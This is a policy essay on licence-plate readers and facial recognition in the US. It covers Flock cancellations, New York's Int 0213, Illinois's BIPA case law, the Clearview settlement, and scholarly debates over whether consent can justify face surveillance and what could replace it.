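Number-plate readers have provoked the largest local opposition to street surveillance in the United States, even though they don't recognise faces. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, sells cities the cameras and software for searching the pictures. An officer can search pictures from the city's own cameras and, where other places share their data, from cameras hundreds of miles away.

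Between 2021 and late August 2026, 214 cities and counties dropped Flock, 90 of them in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The count comes from the *Flock Termination Tracker*, maintained by Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports that the ACLU had counted just over 55 in the year to July, when the Los Angeles police also dropped the company. The two groups cover different periods and may count differently, but both describe a fast-growing movement. Flock has said that it works with more than 5,000 police agencies, so 214 departures would be only roughly 4%.

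Learning who had searched the data changed many councils' minds. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had searched Flock's network on behalf of immigration agents. It also reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety. That August, Flock acknowledged running pilot programmes with federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection, and paused them.

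Similar sharing can happen without the city's knowledge. In a routine audit in May 2026, San Francisco police found that the regional intelligence centre had searched their licence plate database 299 times in about a year for federal or out-of-state agencies. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the police cut off the centre's access. The same centre had earlier run some of their face searches, which helped them get round the city's ban on facial recognition.

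Councils that bought the readers to find stolen cars had not agreed to immigration searches, and drivers had not agreed to either use. Flock replies that each city owns its data and chooses whom to share it with. It also points out that its cameras photograph vehicles on public roads, where anyone can read a plate, and that it normally deletes the pictures after 30 days. Tighter settings and regular audits would deal with some of the abuses. But Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told French that "if you build it, it will be used", and Louisiana's law shows that a state can override a city's promise not to share.

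Police value license plate readers because witnesses often remember a car better than a face. In December 2025, officers in Providence, Rhode Island, used Flock cameras to trace a car connected with the gunman who killed two students at Brown University. In a 2024 study, Flock employees estimated that the company's technology helped solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States, but one of the academics who oversaw the study later told 404 Media that he had concerns about the data.

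Independent evidence on prevention is less encouraging. In a 2011 experiment, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University randomly assigned crime hot spots in two Virginia jurisdictions to receive patrols with plate readers, and found no measurable reduction in crime. Those patrols used a few readers on police cars, so the result may not apply to a dense network of fixed cameras. The readers clearly help with some investigations, but no one knows how many crimes would have gone unsolved without them. A city could find out by publishing its searches and their results before renewing a contract.

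A city that ends its contract with Flock can still read license plates, because other companies sell similar equipment. Tempe, Arizona, however, shut off all 33 of its readers in August 2026 and decided not to replace them, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026). The article appeared in a conservative outlet. Distrust of the cameras crosses party lines, though fear of immigration searches is strongest in Democratic cities.

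### New York's bills

New York is considering the reverse of San Francisco's approach, restricting businesses but not the police. The city bill with the most support, Int 0213, would bar stores, arenas, concert venues and other businesses open to the public from identifying or verifying customers by their faces, irises, voices, fingerprints or walk. Businesses also could not sell or share such data, and a customer could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). The city's existing law bans trade in the data but otherwise requires only a sign.

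The Ban the Scan coalition of 27 organisations, including Amnesty International and the New York Civil Liberties Union, wants to go much further:

| Level | Places or bodies that the coalition's bills would cover |
|---|---|
| New York City | Businesses open to the public, residential buildings and city government |
| New York State | Police, landlords, businesses open to the public and schools |

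Campaigners have concentrated on Madison Square Garden, whose owner used facial recognition to turn away lawyers. In the summer of 2026, hackers exposed data about the company's visitors, and the leaked files included a three-page dossier on Evan Greer, a leading campaigner against the technology. The leak helps the case for a ban because customers can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. In August, Guerrero (2026) reported in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* that some supporters also fear immigration agents could obtain the scans. Shahana Hanif, the council member sponsoring Int 0213, acknowledged that this was still theoretical.

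Madison Square Garden replied that people have always recognised each other's faces and now simply do it electronically. A doorman can remember a few troublemakers, but he could not pick out every lawyer from dozens of firms in a crowd of nearly 20,000. Wegmans has a better argument because it says it looks only for people it has already flagged for misconduct. If New York's shops got results like those of the New Zealand supermarket trial, a complete ban would leave some employees at greater risk. The council could address this risk with a narrow exception for violent offenders, though it would then have to decide who checks the watchlists. A ban on verifying customers might also stop fans from choosing to enter a stadium by face scan, unless the final text exempts them.

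By August 2026, Int 0213 had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council, two more than it needs to pass, and the support of the city's consumer protection commissioner. Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed it in an interview with WIRED, calling it an "important response to this kind of issue", according to a 5 November announcement by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a member of the coalition. The remaining obstacle is the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote and had not endorsed this one as of August.

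On 12 November the council did pass Menin's own bill against "surveillance pricing", or charging customers different prices based on their personal data (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). S.T.O.P. applauded the vote and renewed its call for the facial recognition ban, which was still pending. Sponsors will have to reintroduce in January any state bills that have not passed by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends. The city bill can stay before the council.

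## Could better consent solve the problem, or must something replace it?

Better consent can solve only part of the problem. It suits a company that deals with people one at a time, such as an employer whose staff clock in by fingerprint. But no shop can collect a signature from everyone who passes its camera, so a strict consent rule there works as a ban. Illinois has had such a rule since 2008, and it has changed what companies sell. Some scholars think consent can never justify face surveillance, while others would keep consent but give it less legal power. The main substitutes are duties of loyalty for companies, fixed limits on what data can be used for, and collective decisions.

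### The written release in Illinois

Illinois acted after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and left customers wondering who would get their prints. The state's House of Representatives passed the bill unanimously and without discussion, according to Hartzog's *BIPA*, an essay on the law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, a private company must do three things before it collects a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan:

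1. Tell her in writing that it is collecting or storing the data.
2. Tell her in writing what the data is for and how long the company will keep it.
3. Get a written release, which means informed written consent. An electronic signature is enough.

Some of the law's rules apply no matter what she has signed. The company may not sell her data or otherwise profit from it. It must destroy the data when the purpose for collecting it has been met or within three years of her last contact, whichever comes first.

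This is much closer to valid consent than a sign on a door, but it falls short of the European standard in two ways. An employer may make signing the release a condition of the job, so an employee's agreement need not be freely given. The law also gives people no right to withdraw a release.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) exempts state and local government and their contractors, so it wouldn't require Chicago police to get written consent before scanning faces in a crowd. It also doesn't cover photographs themselves, so it doesn't restrict ordinary CCTV.

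The law's main strength is that people can enforce it themselves. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, plus legal fees. Texas and Washington also regulate biometric data, but they leave enforcement to their attorneys general.

### What a missing signature costs

In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that a person can be "aggrieved" without showing actual harm. The theme park company Six Flags had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without giving the written notice or getting the release that the law requires. His mother, Stacy Rosenbach, sued, but she did not claim that anyone had lost or misused the print, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Supreme Court Holds No Showing of Actual Harm Needed*. A lower court had ruled that she needed to show harm beyond the violation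 itself.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled that people can sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing harm beyond the violation itself. The judges reasoned that the law gives people the power to say no, and a company that never asks takes that power away. "The injury is real and significant," the court wrote. For claims under that law, the ruling removed the main obstacle to privacy lawsuits in America. Judges have usually wanted evidence of lost money or serious distress, which a shopper whose face a camera has scanned can rarely show.

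In 2023 the same court made violations far more expensive by ruling in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company breaks the law again with every scan. An employee who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year for five years is scanned 2,500 times, so the company could owe that one person at least $2.5 million. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion in total.

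The legislature amended the law the next year, in 2024. Someone whose data a company collects repeatedly by the same method can now recover damages only once, so the employee's minimum claim falls to $1,000. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this limit to cases already under way (Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). The court reasoned that the amendment had changed only the remedy, not what companies must do (Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, 2026).

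Large companies can still face large claims for damages. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, puts Apple's possible liability for the faceprints in its Photos app at up to $32.5 billion. That would be $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, or about half the population of Illinois. The final amount could be much lower. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports that on 30 September a judge removed one of the three groups of plaintiffs, though he also held that the data counts as Apple's even when it is encrypted in the cloud.

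### How companies responded

Many companies began asking for signatures, while others kept products out of Illinois. Amazon withheld its doorbell's face-recognition feature there, and Google withheld an app that matched selfies with paintings. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo in the state because it learns its owners' faces. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging system. In 2021 it shut the system down and deleted more than a billion faceprints worldwide, although regulators elsewhere were also putting pressure on it.

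Amazon could get a written release from the homeowner in seconds, but it has no way to get one from the courier, so a company might withdraw a doorbell feature that many customers would happily sign for. BIPA protects bystanders by prohibiting, in practice, devices that scan strangers.

The law works less well where companies can ask people for consent. Lawyers had filed more than 300 class actions under it by June 2019, many of them about time clocks that scan workers' fingerprints. Workers may get some money if their employer never gave them a consent form. Those who are given one sign because they need the job, and their fingerprints go into the same kind of database. Critics conclude that the law has mainly produced lawsuits and paperwork. Hartzog considers it the most effective American law on biometric privacy, but even he objects that companies can harvest consent from busy people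 who click "I Agree".

The criticism of consent forms is fair, because few people read what they accept. The lawsuits are easier to defend, because the threat of them kept several products away from people who had never agreed to anything. Hartzog thought only private lawsuits could really deter companies. That claim has been weaker since 2024, when Texas's attorney general won $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition, but this was the first case the state had brought under a law more than a decade old.

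### The Clearview settlement

Clearview AI is the hardest test for any law based on consent, because it never dealt with the people in its database. The company copied more than 60 billion face images from social media, news sites and other public pages, according to the National Law Review. Police upload a picture of an unknown person and get back possible matches.

BIPA quickly limited Clearview's business. In May 2020, facing lawsuits, the company cancelled its contracts with private customers in Illinois. Two years later it settled an ACLU lawsuit by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private businesses in the United States.

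A separate class action against Clearview has gone worse. The company could not afford a large payment, so in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in it. She valued the stake at $51.75 million, based on a company valuation of $225 million (Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case*, 2025). The class would be paid if Clearview went public or was liquidated, with a share of revenue as one alternative. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* puts the lawyers' share at 39.1%, which would be about $20 million at the judge's valuation, leaving some $31.5 million for everyone else.

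The settlement would have given people who objected to Clearview a financial interest in its success without stopping the company from using their faces. A bipartisan group of states called this unfair and said Clearview should at least offer everyone an opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

The Seventh Circuit threw out the approval in July 2026 because people in certain states would get far more money than the rest of the country, and nobody had negotiated separately for the rest. Judge Hamilton (2026) found nothing inherently wrong with the stake or with letting Clearview carry on. None of the eight original class representatives had agreed to the deal. The lead lawyer replaced them with four others, all from the favoured states, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (2026).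 The case is back with the trial court, so a right to sue has not yet brought this class money or control over their pictures.

### The argument that nobody can consent

Perhaps a better form would not help because face surveillance is something nobody can validly agree to. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, defend this view, building on the law professor Nancy Kim's work on which activities people can consent to at all. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

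1. Consent is valid only if a person can understand what she is risking.
2. Face surveillance puts her obscurity at risk, and she can't foresee who will search for her or what they will learn.
3. So she can't validly consent on her own behalf.
4. Her agreement also makes other people easier to identify.
5. She isn't entitled to give away their anonymity.
6. So her consent could not justify the surveillance even if she understood it perfectly.

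The first three steps form an argument about understanding, and the last three a separate argument about other people. Either would be enough on its own if it were sound.

Anyone who argues that people can't consent to a system they don't understand has to explain why patients can consent to surgery, which few of them understand well. One difference is that a surgeon can tell a patient how often the operation goes wrong. Nobody can give a shopper a similar figure for a face database, because the risk depends on who obtains it and what other data they have. This explanation is convincing for a system with no fixed purpose or end date, but much less so for unlocking a phone, where the owner knows roughly what the scan does.

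Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?* uses a haystack that shrinks as more people press "I Agree" to explain how their consent affects everyone else. If 90 of a building's 100 residents enrol in a facial recognition system with a camera in the lobby, a resident it doesn't recognise must be one of the other ten. If 99 enrol, the system can identify the last resident by elimination, even though she refused.

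This would hardly work in a railway station, because the operator has no list of everyone who might walk through. The danger there is that once enough travellers have enrolled, installing cameras becomes profitable, and the cameras have to scan everybody to find those who agreed.

Facial recognition may also slowly change everyone's expectations. Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even harmless uses make the technology seem ordinary and so lead to worse ones. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes a society "gradually conditioned to being watched", in which people now use face scans to unlock phones and pay for groceries. British police have moved the technology from vans to lampposts and phones, which fits this prediction. However, Australians have become more worried about facial recognition, which the prediction doesn't explain. Familiarity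 may weaken resistance without making people like the cameras, but no one has shown how strong the effect is.

### Would a ban be paternalistic?

One objection to replacing consent is that adults should be able to decide for themselves. A passenger may want to board a plane by face scan, and a blind woman may want glasses that tell her which friend is approaching. Hartzog and Selinger (2019), in *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition*, admit that people "typically don't want to be told what to do", but argue that a company's offer of a choice can rest on a superficial idea of autonomy.

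That reply doesn't help much with the passenger, who may know exactly what she is choosing. A law that stops her for her own good is paternalistic. The argument about other people avoids this problem, because a ban on scanning crowds could protect the other travellers, just as a ban on smoking in restaurants protects the other diners.

But it justifies a ban only where a scan affects others. A phone that checks its owner's face identifies nobody else, and Portland's ban sensibly exempts it. Hartzog would forbid that too, which requires believing that harmless uses reliably lead to harmful ones. He told Northeastern that he couldn't imagine people being better off with facial recognition, even if the law required permission. His view is hard to accept when the police have used the technology to find rape suspects, though someone might still think the harms outweigh that benefit.

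The blind woman's glasses are a harder case because they would have to scan strangers to find her friend, so her wish conflicts with theirs. Her consent can't resolve that conflict, and requiring every stranger to agree would always decide it against her, so somebody has to weigh the two interests.

### Solove's weaker kind of consent

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, agrees that most privacy consent is a fiction but doesn't want to abolish it. Some people would gladly trade their data for a discount, and a government that overrode every badly informed choice would have to manage nearly every use of data. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) therefore proposes that a click or a failure to opt out should give a company only a weak, limited permission, which a regulator or court could cancel.

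He thinks stricter consent rules can even backfire. Europeans click "accept" on cookie notices to make them go away, and the company then has a record of express consent that may embolden it to do more with the data. If the law knows that the consent is doubtful, Solove argues, it should make sure that the deal is good for the person. He attaches four duties:

- **Obtaining consent appropriately.** The method must suit the risk. Notice with an opt-out may do for trivial uses, but riskier ones need an opt-in, and the riskiest need warnings that slow people down. Trickery makes the consent invalid.
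- **Respecting reasonable expectations.** A company can't rely on consent for a use that people would not reasonably expect. Adding a line about AI training to the privacy notice would not be enough.
- **Loyalty.** The company must put people's interests before its own. Most clauses that force customers into arbitration would fail.
- **Avoiding unreasonable risk.** Consent can't cover an unreasonable danger to the person or to society. Solove compares this to a supermarket, where people may choose unhealthy food but not tainted food.

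The proposal would do more for chatbot users than another "I agree" box. However, a company could change what people can reasonably expect just by announcing its plans, as Meta did in the Cologne case, so the duty works only if regulators ask what people should be able to expect.

Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, points out that Solove doesn't say where high risk begins. She wants meaningful consent at every level of risk and thinks judges could draw on contract cases such as *Specht v. Netscape*. But clearer notices still wouldn't make people read them. Solove leaves the boundaries vague on purpose because he wants companies to feel uneasy about using data. Large companies can hire lawyers to advise them on those boundaries, but a small shop might just guess where they are.

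His proposal also mainly covers transactions. The courier at the door hasn't bought anything or clicked "agree", so there is no agreement to regulate, not even a fictional one. Signalling tools might let bystanders refuse some recordings, but otherwise only rules that don't depend on consent can protect them.

### Three substitutes

Each of the main substitutes gives the decision to somebody different.

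| Substitute | Who decides | What it can prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | The company first, then a regulator or court | Uses that benefit the company at people's expense | The duty is vague, and enforcement usually comes after the harm |
| Fixed limits on purpose | The legislature | Any use outside the permitted list | The list can grow or leave gaps |
| Collective decision | Residents, voters or their representatives | Systems that a community doesn't want | Minorities can lose, and officials can ignore advice |

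Supporters of a duty of loyalty compare companies that hold personal data to doctors and lawyers, who know more than their clients and must not exploit them. The comparison is weakest where a company earns its money from the data. Lina Khan and David Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) objects that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may be the opposite of users'. A statute could put the duty to users first, but a company that relies on targeted advertising would then have to change how it makes money.

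Fixed limits, such as BIPA's ban on selling biometric data and the EU's list of crimes for which police may use live facial recognition, are easier to enforce because nobody has to judge a company's motives. But lawmakers have to foresee the abuse. New York's ban on trading face data did not stop Madison Square Garden from using facial recognition to keep out lawyers. Lists can also grow under pressure, as the list of crimes in New Orleans nearly did.

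One way to decide collectively is for a city council to vote before the city buys equipment. Another is to ask a small group of ordinary people to study the question first. The Ada Lovelace Institute tried this in 2020 with its Citizens' Biometrics Council, which brought together 50 members of the British public. The institute wanted members from a wide range of backgrounds, and it also ran workshops with people whom the technology might affect disproportionately, such as disabled people.

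The members first met in person in Bristol and Manchester, then continued online because of the pandemic. They heard from police, developers, regulators and campaigners, questioned them, and discussed what is and isn't acceptable in the use of biometric technology. The institute published their conclusions in March 2021. They made three main recommendations:

- broader legislation and regulation for biometric technologies
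- an independent body with real authority to oversee them
- minimum standards for how organisations design and use them

The council's fifty members can't show what the country thinks, and whoever picks the speakers can influence the result. But unlike most people who answer a survey about a system they barely know, the members had heard both sides. They asked for conditions on use rather than a blanket ban or unrestricted use by operators. The council could only advise, and more than five years passed before the government promised a statute and a watchdog for police facial recognition. Nothing shows that the council's report led to that promise.

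### One shop camera under each rule

Suppose a supermarket wants to add facial recognition to the camera at its door. It wants to spot people who have attacked staff, spot suspected shoplifters, and recognise returning customers so that it can advertise to them.

| Rule | People who attacked staff | Suspected shoplifters | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's written release | No, unless everyone scanned signs | No, unless everyone scanned signs | No, unless everyone scanned signs |
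| Duty of loyalty | Probably | Doubtful | Almost certainly not |
| Law that permits only searches for violent offenders | Yes | No | No |
| Decision by local residents | Depends on the town | Depends on the town | Possible, but unlikely |

The Illinois rule has the same result in every column because it has no exception for preventing crime. It protects shoppers' anonymity completely, but it leaves staff without a tool that seems to have reduced serious harm in New Zealand's supermarket trial.

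A duty of loyalty would require the shop to consider what its customers gain from its watchlist. They are safer if a violent man can't get in. They gain less from catching shoplifters, though the shop could argue that theft raises prices. But the employees are in the most danger, and a strict duty to put shoppers first might not count their safety. It is also unclear what the shop owes a customer on the watchlist who may have done nothing wrong.

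The fixed limit is the simplest to check. An inspector could look at the watchlist, ask for the evidence of violence behind each entry, and see whether the shop deletes everyone else's data. The shop would have an incentive to describe an argument over a refund as a threat, so the law would need to define violence carefully. Unless the law also required proof of need, the limit would treat a shop with weekly assaults the same as one with a single incident in ten years.

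Local residents could tell those two stores apart. A town might license the cameras much as it licenses the sale of alcohol, with a public hearing, conditions and a review after a year. A panel of residents could study the shop's figures before the council voted. Customers who objected might still lose, and people who are more likely to be misidentified could be a small minority of voters, so national law would need to set limits that a town couldn't vote away. A supermarket chain would dislike different rules in each town, but comparing towns with and without the cameras would help show whether they made anyone safer.
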